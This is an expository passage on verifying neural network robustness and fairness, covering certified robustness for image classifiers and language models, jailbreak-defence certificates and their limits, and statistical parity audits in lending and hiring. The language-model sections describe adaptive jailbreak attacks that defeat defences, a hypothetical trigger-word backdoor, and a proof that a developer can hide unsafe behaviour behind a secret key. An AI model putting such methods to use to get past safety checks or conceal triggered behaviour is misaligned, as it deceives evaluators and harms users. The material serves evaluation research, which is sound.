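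Athavale and colleagues work on global robustness, which covers all possible inputs in advance. Their definition requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class only if the network is confident about both. Without the confidence condition, no useful classifier could meet the definition, because inputs on either side of a boundary between classes can be arbitrarily close together. The property can still hold if a small change turns a picture classified as a dog with 95 per cent confidence into one classified as a cat with 60 per cent confidence. This exception is reasonable because a careful user would reject the second answer anyway.

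Proving this is much harder, because the tool has to consider every pair of inputs. Earlier methods could handle only about 15 ReLU neurons. The new tool verified networks with one layer of 500 neurons or six layers of 50. That is enough for some small networks in actual use, but ordinary image classifiers are far larger.

When a system has few inputs, tools can already prove properties over large regions of the input space. The ACAS Xu networks, a long-standing test case, advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons, and the properties to be proved cover ranges of flight conditions. In early work, some of these properties took days to check, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

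### Are small pixel changes the threat that matters?

Researchers use small distances because a tiny change to an image should not alter its correct class, and because the set of images within a small distance is mathematically convenient. But if a proof covers changes of up to two brightness levels, an attacker can try three, which people are no more likely to notice. The proof also doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, or a photograph taken from another angle, which changes nearly all of them.

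A few benchmarks define the perturbation set by a physical change instead. In one, a camera in an indoor scene moves or turns very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. The winner of VNN-COMP 2026 proved robustness in 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. However, the benchmark replaces the camera views with a range for each pixel, and these ranges include images that no camera position would produce. The proofs therefore cover more than the movement, and some of the counterexamples may never occur in reality.

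Another benchmark covers handwritten digits that have been slanted. A second neural network generates the slanted images, and the tools verify the two networks together. Six tools settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. The proofs cover the slants that the generating network can produce, and someone has to establish separately that these match the slants that occur in practice.

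Small perturbation sets make more sense when their limits come from the application. The lender in the earlier example chose 2 per cent because stated incomes may be off by about that much. Bound propagation could extend the claim from income to all ten entries on the form without testing every combination. The aerospace company Collins supplied a benchmark of 62 problems on networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings. Seven tools settled all 62, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The robustness problems among them allow between two and 16 inputs to vary by 5 to 40 per cent, and an engineer can compare that variation with the known accuracy of the sensors. Photographs from strangers have no such specification, and for text even the measure of distance is hard to choose, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

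## What robustness claims can be backed for language models?

A robustness proof for an image classifier covers every picture within a small distance of the original. Text has no comparable small changes, because a language model reads tokens (words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary), and an attacker either replaces a token or leaves it alone. The number of changed tokens can serve as a distance, but it poorly reflects differences in meaning. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a set of small edits includes some requests that should get a different answer. The set also leaves out most rewordings that should get the same answer, since two paraphrases may have no words in common.

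The property is also harder to define. A computer can easily check whether a classifier gives an image the same label, but deciding whether an answer is harmful requires a judge. For this, researchers often use a second model or a list of typical refusal phrases. A judge that only looks for such phrases will pass an answer that apologizes and then gives dangerous instructions.

### Too many prompts to try

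With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible prompts of ten tokens. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to try them all.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) explains that any sound verifier that can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. Suppose the verifier has tried every prompt except one and found no harmful answer. It still cannot tell whether the model is always safe or fails only on the remaining prompt. Choosing prompts at random helps little, because a verifier must try 95 per cent of all prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single bad one.

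*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar result for failures that are rare but not unique. As the rule of three implies, n random tests can't rule out a failure much rarer than 1 in n. This limit holds even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers.

These results apply to verifiers that assume nothing about the model and must cover a huge set of prompts. A developer can therefore make a claim about fewer prompts or let the verifier use the model's parameters.

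### Bounds for one prompt

A robustness claim can cover as little as a single prompt. Even then, a model can give many responses, because it usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution. *BEAVER* (2025) computes bounds on the probability that the response to a fixed prompt has a property that software can check. It explores possible responses token by token, multiplying the token probabilities to get the probability of each response. Suppose it has found responses with a total probability of 0.90 that have the property, and others with a total of 0.03 that don't. The true probability must then lie between 0.90 and 0.97, whatever the unexplored responses contain.

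*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar search to find harmful responses. It produces a lower limit on the probability of harm, which can refute a safety claim but can't support one. The limit also depends on which judge is used to decide whether a response is harmful.

*Lumos* (2025) samples 50 adversarial versions of each request instead of testing a single wording. Across ten requests, the median lower limit on the probability of a safe answer was 0.57 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.77 for Qwen3-4B. For three of the ten, the lower limit was zero for both models, and Qwen's upper limit was 0.21, so Qwen would usually answer adversarial versions of those requests unsafely. These limits apply to attacks drawn at random from the testers' own collection, and an attacker who picks the most effective one or writes a new one may succeed more often.

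### Taking a vote over masked prompts

To cover every change of a certain kind, researchers have adapted randomised smoothing from images. Instead of adding noise to colour values, the system hides or replaces some of the words. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Choose the changes that the claim covers, such as replacing any d of the prompt's n words.
2. Make many copies of the prompt. Each copy keeps s words, chosen at random, and masks the rest.
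3. Classify each copy, for example as harmful or harmless, and return the majority verdict.
4. Calculate how many votes the d changed words could affect.

A changed word can affect a copy only if the copy keeps it. The largest share of copies that the attacker can influence is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With two possible verdicts, a majority share of p survives the attack if p − Δ is above one half. As with images, the system estimates a lower limit for p from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen confidence.

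Suppose a prompt has 20 words and each copy keeps four. Then Δ is 0.20 for one changed word, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three, so even a unanimous vote is certified against only two changes. If each copy keeps two words, a unanimous vote is certified against five changes, but the model has to recognise a harmful request from two of its 20 words.

For a single change, Δ is s/n, the share of words each copy keeps, so the method can certify nothing if the copies keep half of the words or more. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses copies that keep 70 per cent of the tokens, yet it reports that Llama-3-8B's refusals survive any five token changes for 73.5 per cent of harmful requests. Its theorem requires the winning verdict to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the share of copies that miss every changed token,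 but its proof arrives at 2 − 2ρ. For one change, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, when the largest possible lead is 1.

A counterexample confirms the error. A hypothetical model refuses every harmful request unless it sees one trigger word, so the vote to refuse the original request is unanimous. If an attacker replaces one word of the request with the trigger, the trigger appears in 70 per cent of the copies and the majority vote is to comply. The 73.5 per cent figure is therefore not an established guarantee, although the calculations used 100,000 samples and about 450 hours of GPU time.

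### Certificates that depend on the attack

Other certificates are mathematically correct but assume something about the attacker. SmoothLLM, an early defence of this kind, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on whether the model's answers are harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its certificate. If each of N copies independently defeats the attack with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability

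Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With 11 copies and α at 0.8, this is about 98.8 per cent. However, the certificate's calculation of α assumes that the attack always fails once k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this on two known types of attack and found that their success rate falls gradually as more characters change, instead of dropping to zero. It replaces the assumption with a small probability that the attack still works, which it fits to the measured attacks. The new bound is more realistic, but a sturdier attack may not follow the fitted curve.

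### How many changes the certificates cover

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certified GPT-3.5 on film reviews, news articles and mathematical word problems, using 1,000 copies of each text with masked words replaced by synonyms. Two features of the method weaken the guarantee. First, a language model removes the less informative words, and the certificate counts changes only in the shortened text, even though a change to the full text could affect which words the model removes. Second, the method multiplies Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how stable the model is when synonyms fill the gaps. Setting γ below 1 allows more changes, but the certificate then depends on the model being that stable.

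Two other groups certified safety detectors, models that decide whether a request is harmful before a chatbot answers it. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues randomly replaced tokens with others from the vocabulary. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), Delattre, Wu and colleagues did the same to the text given to LLaVA-Guard, which checks text and images together, and added noise to the images.

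| Source | System | Changes covered | Average number certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, film reviews | Replaced words | 1.58 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, news articles | Replaced words | 3.51 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, word problems | Replaced words | 1.16 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o safety detector | Replaced tokens anywhere | 2.02 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B safety detector | Tokens in a region at the end of the prompt | 6.41 |
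| Delattre and colleagues | LLaVA-Guard, text attacks only | Tokens added at the end | 3.26 |
| Delattre and colleagues | LLaVA-Guard, text attacks only | Changed tokens anywhere | 1.02 |

When the attacker could also alter the image, LLaVA-Guard's certificates covered an average of 3.07 added tokens, or 0.33 tokens changed anywhere. These averages are biased upward because Delattre and colleagues calculated them on 100 examples for which at least one method had certified something. Each certificate required 10,000 noisy copies of the input, which took about 500 seconds per example for text and image together on an H100, a high-end AI processor. A faster version that covered only text took about 44 seconds.

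The rule for flagging a request also makes these certificates easier to obtain. Delattre and colleagues' detector gives the verdict "unsafe" if the estimated share of copies judged unsafe exceeds 0.0046 per cent (about one in 22,000), a threshold taken from Chen and colleagues, rather than requiring a majority. An attacker must therefore suppress nearly every alarm, but very few false alarms are enough to block a harmless request. The certificate covers only the "unsafe" verdict, so a detector that flagged everything would pass. An auditor should therefore also ask how often the detector blocks harmless requests at the same threshold.

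Many realistic attacks fall outside all of these sets. The suffix certificates don't cover changes to the request itself, and the word-replacement certificates don't cover added words. An attacker who rephrases the whole request, translates it or spreads it over several messages will usually exceed any limit in the table. Chen and colleagues tested suffixes of 20 tokens, about three times the longest average in the table, and point out that a suffix that long can turn a harmful request into what looks like a harmless one.

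### Proofs that use the model's parameters

The bound-propagation tools for image classifiers can in principle cover a whole language model, but attention is difficult to handle. This is the step in language models and other transformers that sets how much each token draws on the others. Each layer of a simple ReLU network multiplies uncertain values by fixed parameters, whereas attention multiplies two uncertain values together, and their product is hard to enclose between straight lines.

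Suppose two values q and k each lie between 0 and 1. Their product is then at most q, and also at most k. If q is 1 and k is 0, the first bound gives 1, and the second gives the correct answer, 0. An earlier method always used the first type of bound. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both by writing the smaller of q and k as

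q − ReLU(q − k).

Existing tools have good linear bounds for ReLU. With these bounds, the upper bound on the product becomes (1 − α)q + αk, and the program searches for the values of α between 0 and 1 that give the tightest final result.

Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 verification tasks on ten small models that classify reviews as positive or negative. In models with six layers, their method could certify perturbations up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. But each task changed only one word, by shifting the numbers in its embedding. The proof covers replacing the word with a synonym only if the synonym's embedding lies within the certified distance. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as "still at a very early stage".

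Lipschitz certificates, which worked for an image classifier with two billion parameters, look less promising for text. Agarwal and colleagues argue that limiting how fast the output can change as the input changes prevents attention from focusing sharply on one token, which language models need to do. The limit also applies to distances between embeddings, which don't correspond closely to changes in the text.

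### Bounds on single layers of GPT-2

Even the largest language models in this research are small. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that the token receiving the most attention stays the same when the embeddings of all tokens shift slightly. They succeeded in 70.2 per cent of cases in the first layer and 47.9 per cent in the second. A search for counterexamples found none in 72.7 per cent of first-layer cases and 78.1 per cent of second-layer cases, so nearly every case in the first layer is settled, but about 30 per cent of those in the second remain open. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes.

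They also tested GPT-2's final output on 50 texts. In 45 of them, the most likely next token stayed ahead of its 19 closest competitors under every permitted shift. It stayed ahead of the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in 20 texts.

These shifts were only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so they don't include changing even one word. The results beyond the first layer also depend on an error estimate from samples, which the researchers enlarge by a safety factor. They found no counterexample to any certificate, but a sampled estimate can miss the worst case, so these results are weaker than proofs.

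Even a complete proof about one attention layer would not guarantee that the model's answer stays the same. The layer may keep attending to the same token while the information it takes from that token changes, and later layers can amplify the difference. To prove something about the whole model, a tool has to ensure that each layer's proof covers every output the previous layer can produce.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) measures how far GPT-2 is from meeting this condition. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how much each layer can differ from a network trained to imitate it in a form people can interpret. Because the tools can't yet handle the full model, they built each layer's input set from sampled points instead of computing every input that could reach it. The sets are still too small to link the proofs, by a factor of five at layer 6.

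Better tools might still fail to verify the claim, because GPT-2 isn't very robust. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, the model's next-token prediction changed in 21 per cent of cases. A sound verifier, however fast, would have to reject those cases.

### What adversarial testing can support

Those synonym swaps are a simple adversarial test. Adversarial testing is the main evidence available for the large models that people use. As with images, a successful attack refutes a robustness claim, but failed attacks show only that those testers, with their access to the system and their budget, didn't find a failure.

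Chen and colleagues tested defences on three open models using 50 harmful requests, with full access to each model and its defence. They counted a response as safe if its wording matched a refusal. Four defences that involve no randomness had all looked useful against weaker attacks, but in this test the models refused none of the requests in 11 of the 12 combinations of defence and model, and 2 per cent in the twelfth.

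The result depended heavily on the testers' methods. Against one defence for Llama-3-8B, an attack designed for the undefended model succeeded 8 per cent of the time. An attack designed for the model and defence together succeeded 88 per cent of the time with the same limit of 100 search steps per request, and 99.3 per cent of the time with up to 500 steps. A developer who stopped after the first test could have truthfully reported that the defence blocked 92 per cent of attacks.

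The attack's success also depended on chance. One variant, run three times on the same requests with different random starting points, succeeded on 4, 42 and 82 per cent of them. A report based on a single run could have made the defence look very strong or very weak.

Defences that alter the prompt at random did much better in the same tests, with refusal rates of 62 to 88 per cent. Chen and colleagues don't accept these figures as evidence of real robustness, because randomness makes it harder to identify which changes help when searching for an attack. The certificates cover a few tokens and the failed attacks used 20, so nobody knows whether a successful attack exists between those lengths.

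A dishonest developer can make failures even harder to find. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can hide a model's unsafe behaviour behind a secret key so well that no tester with realistic computing power can tell the model from a safe one by querying it. Access to the model's internal values can overcome this limit.

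Robustness claims remain uncertain even after thousands of hours of testing. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a version of its Claude model with extra filters. Nobody found a single technique that made it answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then invited the public to attack an updated version, and in about a week 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. One of them found a technique that worked on every question in the challenge. The two versions differed, so this didn't refute the earlier result, but it shows that one group's failure to break a system can be weak evidence that the next group will fail too.

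A developer can still make a precise claim from a failed attack. Suppose an auditor draws 50 requests at random from a defined collection, attacks each with up to 500 search steps and full access, and never succeeds. The auditor can then say with 95 per cent confidence, using the formula behind the rule of three, that the same attack with the same budget would succeed on at most 5.8 per cent of the collection. The claim should name the model version, the defence, the judge of harm and the number of runs.

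## How can statistical parity between groups be established?

Robustness claims concern how a system responds when an input changes. A claim of statistical parity concerns how often the system decides in favour of different groups of people. If a lender's applicants belong to two groups, A and B, its model satisfies statistical parity when

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B).

Two rates almost never match exactly, so a developer claims that they are close. Closeness can be measured by the parity gap, which is the difference between the rates, or by the selection-rate ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher one. If the lender approves 30 per cent of group A and 27 per cent of group B, the gap is 3 percentage points and the ratio is 0.9. An auditor can calculate both from decisions and group labels, without knowing which applicants would have repaid.

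The developer has to state whether the claim uses the difference between the groups' rates or their ratio, because the same rates can pass one test and fail the other. Rates of 60 and 52 per cent differ by eight points, which exceeds the five-point tolerance given as an example in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026), but their ratio is 0.87, which complies with the four-fifths rule used in American hiring cases. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, although this is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination. Conversely, rates of 2 and 1 per cent are within the five-point tolerance but fail the four-fifths rule, because their ratio is 0.5. The ratio also depends on which outcome the developer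 counts. If a lender approves 98 per cent of one group and 96 per cent of the other, the ratio of approvals is 0.98 but the ratio of refusals is 0.5.

### What an audit of 2,000 applicants can show

Suppose the rates of 30 and 27 per cent come from random samples of 1,000 applicants in each group. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020, or 2 points.

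The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 3 points, so it runs from about −1 to 7. It includes zero, so the audit has not shown any difference between the groups. It also extends above 5, so the audit has not shown parity within 5 points. The interval for the ratio runs from about 0.78 to 1.03, so the audit has not shown whether the model complies with the four-fifths rule.

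The developer could truthfully report that the audit found no statistically significant difference. But a developer who collects less data is more likely to be able to say this. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that a significance test therefore cannot provide positive evidence of fairness. They recommend equivalence testing, which comes from drug regulation, where it shows that two products are close enough to count as the same. The test starts from the assumption that the gap is too large, and the developer has to disprove it:

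1. Fix a tolerance before seeing the data, such as 5 points.
2. Test whether the data rule out a gap of 5 points or more in favour of group A, with a 5 per cent chance of error.
3. Do the same for a gap of 5 points or more in favour of group B.
4. Claim parity within 5 points only if both tests succeed.

This amounts to checking that the 90 per cent interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. In the lender's audit it runs from −0.3 to 6.3, so the lender cannot make the claim. Besides pass and fail, Huang and Hooker allow a verdict of insufficient information, which is much like "Unresolved" in *R-BED*. The lender's audit receives this verdict.

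A 95 per cent interval of ±1 point requires

n = 1.96² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.73) / 0.01² ≈ 15,600 people in each group.

If the measured rates stayed the same, the interval would then run from 2 to 4 points. The audit would show both that the groups have different approval rates and that the gap is within 5 points. A developer who only needs to show parity within 5 points may need fewer people, depending on the true gap. For an 80 per cent chance of passing the equivalence test, the developer needs about 1,400 people per group if the true gap is zero, 6,300 if it is 3 points, and 25,000 if it is 4.

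An auditor can also start from the opposite assumption, that the gap is tolerable, and look for evidence against it, as in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026). On the lender's data, such a test would find no violation, even though the equivalence test did not establish parity. The appropriate default depends on how the auditor will use the result. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, which prioritizes avoiding false accusations, from screening, which prioritizes missing as few violations as possible. A regulator who wants to fine a lender should certify a violation, but a lender who advertises parity should have to pass an equivalence test.

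### Auditing by chosen queries

An auditor who can send made-up applications to the model may need far fewer than a random sample would require. Suppose the auditor knows that the model approves everyone above some income and ignores everything else. By repeatedly halving the possible range, the auditor can find the cut-off among a million whole-dollar incomes in twenty queries. The auditor can then calculate each group's approval rate from public data on its incomes.

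More generally, the auditor keeps track of all the models that would have given the answers received so far. Each has its own parity gap, and the range of these gaps measures the auditor's remaining uncertainty. The next query should be the one most likely to narrow that range. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) began the theory of such audits and worked out the minimum number of queries they need. Later methods differ in how much of the model they reconstruct. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) estimates the gap directly, without first reconstructing the model.

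*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applies the idea to language models that score text for properties such as toxicity. The auditor trains smaller models to imitate the scores, then looks for the largest and smallest fairness gaps among the imitations that match the answers received so far. Some ways of choosing queries work only once the imitation is reliable, which took roughly 500 to 750 queries. Ranking possible queries by how much the imitations disagree about them worked earlier, because it requires only a sensible order, not accurate scores.

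The approach can give the wrong result if its assumption about which models are possible is false. For example, if the lender demands a higher income in some postcodes, an auditor who varies only income will find one cut-off and miscalculate the gap between groups. The auditor also needs realistic population data, and a developer who recognises the auditor's queries can answer them differently from ordinary ones.

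### Proving parity for an assumed population

An auditor who has the model itself can calculate the gap between groups for a population described by a formula. Suppose the model approves people with incomes above $55,000. The auditor assumes that incomes in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10,000, and that the mean is $50,000 in group A and $49,000 in group B. The model then approves 30.9 per cent of group A and 27.4 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.89. This calculation is a proof, so it has no sampling error.

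If group B's mean income is really $46,000, its approval rate is 18.4 per cent and the ratio is 0.60. The model is the same and the proof is still mathematically correct, but the proof assumes a different mean income for group B.

For models too complicated to calculate by hand, *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) draws artificial people from the assumed population and runs the model on them until it can decide, with a chosen confidence, whether the ratio is at least 0.8. Narrowing the interval from ±1 point to ±0.1 takes a hundred times as many people, or about 1.6 million per group, which is practical with artificial people and a small model but would not be feasible with real applicants. Cryptography can keep the model secret during such a calculation, but the result still depends on how realistic the assumed population is.

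### Missing and inferred group labels

Every method so far requires the auditor to know who belongs to which group. Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and a company may be unable or unwilling to ask. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far off a result could be. If group B has s approvals among n known members, and x applicants have no label, B's true approval rate must lie between

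s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Both limits assume that all the unlabelled applicants belong to group B. The lower limit assumes that the lender refused them all, and the upper limit assumes that it approved them all. If the lender approved 270 of 1,000 known members of group B and there are 200 unlabelled applicants, group B's approval rate lies between 22.5 and 39.2 per cent. Group A's rate is 30 per cent, so the ratio of B's rate to A's is between 0.75 and 1.31. The limits are deliberately extreme, since unlabelled applicants rarely all come from one group, but a developer who wants to rule out the low values has to find out which group these applicants belong to.

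Some auditors infer race from names and addresses instead. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the inference mislabels 10 per cent of each, regardless of the lender's decision. The people labelled A are then 90 per cent A and 10 per cent B, and the people labelled B are the reverse, so the measured gap is 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1) times the true one. A true gap of 6 points would appear as 4.8 and pass a five-point limit in a large enough sample. But if the auditor infers race from postcodes and the model also relies on them, the measured gap may mostly reflect differences between neighbourhoods and overstate the gap between racial groups.

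### Which groups and which population?

Statistical parity can hold between men and women and between groups A and B without holding between their four combinations. Suppose the combinations below are equally large.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% approved | 20% approved |
| Group B | 20% approved | 40% approved |

The lender approves 30 per cent of men, of women, of group A and of group B, but it approves men in group A at twice the rate of women in group A.

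Testing the combinations takes a lot of data, as it does with slices. Two sexes and seven racial categories make 14 groups and 91 pairs to compare. Tang and colleagues' method can be combined with a limit on the rate of false flags, but if a group makes up 2 per cent of applicants, the lender still needs 780,000 applicants to find 15,600 members of that group.

The choice of population can also reverse the result. Suppose two employers use the same hiring tool. One receives 800 applications from group A and 200 from group B, and selects half of each group. The other receives 200 from A and 800 from B, and selects 10 per cent of each group. Each employer has parity, but in the pooled data the tool selects 42 per cent of group A and 18 per cent of group B, because most of group B applied to the more selective employer. Pooling can also hide a violation, for example if one employer favours A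 and the other favours B by the same amount.

A parity claim should state whose applicants it covers and over what period. If the auditor has the decision on every applicant from last year, they can calculate that year's gap in approval rates exactly, and they need an interval only for claims about future applicants. Even an exact figure leaves out people who never applied, so a lender could raise group B's approval rate by discouraging weaker candidates in that group from applying.

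### Parity when the population shifts

Even if the lender achieves parity this year, next year's applicants may be different. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, calculate the worst gap over all populations within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the audited one, the distance that also measured shifts in the transport certificate. Their method asks which decisions would change if people's features moved slightly:

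1. For each person, find the smallest change in features that would reverse the model's decision.
2. Keep only the reversals that would widen the gap.
3. Make these reversals in order of how much they widen the gap for the movement they need, until the movement reaches the permitted total.

In the tested version, the average squared movement per person may not exceed δ². Suppose an audit covers 1,000 people, half in each group, and δ is 0.01. The total squared movement can then be at most 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. If 40 people are each 0.05 away from a reversal that would widen the gap, each reversal uses 0.05² = 0.0025 of that total, so all 40 decisions can change. Each reversal shifts a group's approval rate by 1/500, so the gap grows by 8 percentage points. If group B had only 100 members, each reversal in that group would shift its rate by a full percentage point, which is why small minorities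 are hard to certify.

Ehyaei and colleagues first tested how stable ordinary parity measurements are, using eight datasets on subjects such as income, credit, health spending and law school. For each dataset, they drew a sample of 1,000 people and measured the gap, 10,000 times over. The results varied widely even when the model stayed the same, especially on HELOC, a set of applications for home-equity credit. Much of that variation is expected, because with 500 people per group and approval rates near 50 per cent, the earlier formula gives an interval of about ±6 points.

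They then trained 10,000 models on samples of 1,000 people from HELOC. The groups were people above and below the median age. For each model, they compared the worst-case gap calculated from the sample with the gap in the full dataset. The worst case was typically larger, as the theory predicts, but they do not report how often. The main text gives δ as 0.01, while the appendix lists 0.001 and only 1,000 runs, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to find out which values are right.

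The certificate also applies only if each group's size and base rate stay the same. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the outcome that the model is trained to predict, such as repaying a loan. The guarantee therefore does not cover a recession that causes more defaults in one group than in the other, however large the chosen δ.

### What a system with parity can still do

If 80 per cent of applicants in group A and 60 per cent in group B would repay a loan, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people and have a parity gap of 20 points. To reach parity, the lender would have to refuse some applicants who would repay, approve some who would default, or both.

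A lender can also satisfy parity while treating one group carelessly. It could approve 30 per cent of each group, selecting carefully in group A and at random in group B. Perhaps 95 per cent of the approved borrowers in group A would then repay, against 60 per cent in group B. The parity gap is zero, but the most reliable applicants in group B have no better chance of a loan than the least reliable ones. The lender's records would also make group B look like a bad risk, which could be used to justify worse treatment later. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues warned of this in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). An auditor can detect it by comparing the two groups' repayment rates among approved borrowers, but that tests a different fairness criterion.

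### Why fairness criteria conflict

Many people would want a fair lender to meet several criteria at once. Applicants who would repay should be approved at the same rate in both groups, and so should applicants who would default. Approved borrowers should also be equally likely to repay in both groups. A lender can meet combinations of these criteria only under narrow conditions.

| Criteria required together | Possible only if |
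|---|---|
| Statistical parity; equal approval rates among repayers and among defaulters | Base rates are equal, or the model approves repayers and defaulters equally often |
| Statistical parity; equal repayment rates among approved applicants and among refused ones | Base rates are equal |
| Equal approval rates among repayers and among defaulters; equal repayment rates among approved applicants | Base rates are equal, or approved applicants all repay or all default |

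The first row takes one line to prove. Let p be a group's base rate, t the approval rate among repayers and f the approval rate among defaulters. The group's overall approval rate is pt + (1 − p)f. If t and f are the same in both groups, the parity gap is

(p_A − p_B) × (t − f),

which is zero only if one of the two factors is zero. Alexandra Chouldechova published the result in the last row in 2017. In work published the same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem for risk scores. Scores that are calibrated within each group can have equal averages among repayers and equal averages among defaulters only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

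These theorems concern exact equality. When a developer allows a tolerance, the formula shows how much conflict remains. If t is 0.75 and f is 0.25, base rates of 80 and 60 per cent produce a parity gap of 10 percentage points. Base rates of 64 and 60 per cent produce a gap of 2 points, so a lender could have equal error rates and still claim parity within 5 points.

### When is parity the right criterion?

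The strength of the perfect-predictor objection depends on whether the measured base rates are right. Suppose an employer trains a model on managers' ratings, and the managers rated 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B as good workers. If they underrated group B and the true figure is 80 per cent for both, a model that perfectly predicts the ratings reproduces their prejudice. The model would still satisfy the criteria that use outcomes, because the ratings are treated as the true outcomes. Statistical parity doesn't depend on the ratings, so testing for it would reveal the 20-point gap in the model's predictions. Lenders have a related problem, since they see repayment only from people they approved.

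In some uses, no outcome could justify a difference between groups. Huang and Hooker cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of an advertising algorithm that showed ads for science and technology careers to fewer women than men. The gap arose because the algorithm was minimising cost and advertisers were paying more to reach women, not because of the women's suitability for the jobs. Parity is also quick to check. A lender knows its approval rates immediately but may wait years to learn who repays.

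*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's paper about its own product, rejects equal approval rates as a goal for systems that help decide whether an insurer will cover a treatment. Approval should depend on how severe a patient's disease is and whether guidelines recommend the treatment, and both can differ between groups. Requiring equal rates could therefore encourage clinically inappropriate decisions. The company has an interest in avoiding a test that its product might fail, but the argument is sound where the medical differences are real.

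Exact parity can also greatly reduce accuracy. In simulations in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026), removing almost half of the original gap increased error only about a quarter as much as exact parity did. A developer can therefore often reduce a gap substantially with a modest loss of accuracy, which is a practical reason for setting a tolerance.

Conditional parity is a compromise that compares only people who are alike in legitimate respects, such as drivers with the same accident risk. Huang and Hooker tested it on premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. Every insurer failed, quoting premiums $34 to $158 per year higher in minority postcode areas than in white areas of comparable risk. The data describe areas rather than individual drivers, so Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration, not a definitive audit of any insurer.

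They also found that the usual statistics for such tests are wrong. An auditor typically fits a line relating price to risk factors and race, and treats deviations from it as random noise. But a pricing algorithm always gives the same driver the same price, so the deviations only show that the line has the wrong shape. Correcting for this changed some standard errors by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction.

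The correction matters even more in tests for proxy discrimination, where a factor such as postcode stands in for race. The auditor estimates the factor's effect on price twice, with and without race in the calculation, and checks whether it shifts. For two estimates a and b,

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b).

The standard formula leaves out the last term, although both estimates come from the same prices and tend to move together. Omitting it overstates the uncertainty and hides real shifts. The standard formula flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the corrected formula, the shift was statistically significant for all of them, and for 16 it also exceeded the threshold for concern.

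Conditional parity shifts the dispute to the question of which factors are legitimate. An insurer that charges more in minority areas may pass if the auditor accepts postcode as a measure of risk, but may fail with the same prices if the auditor rejects it.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires audits based on selection rates. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to testimony by Mayuga (2025), then head of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The law has been in effect since July 2023 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Employers must publish a summary with selection rates and ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

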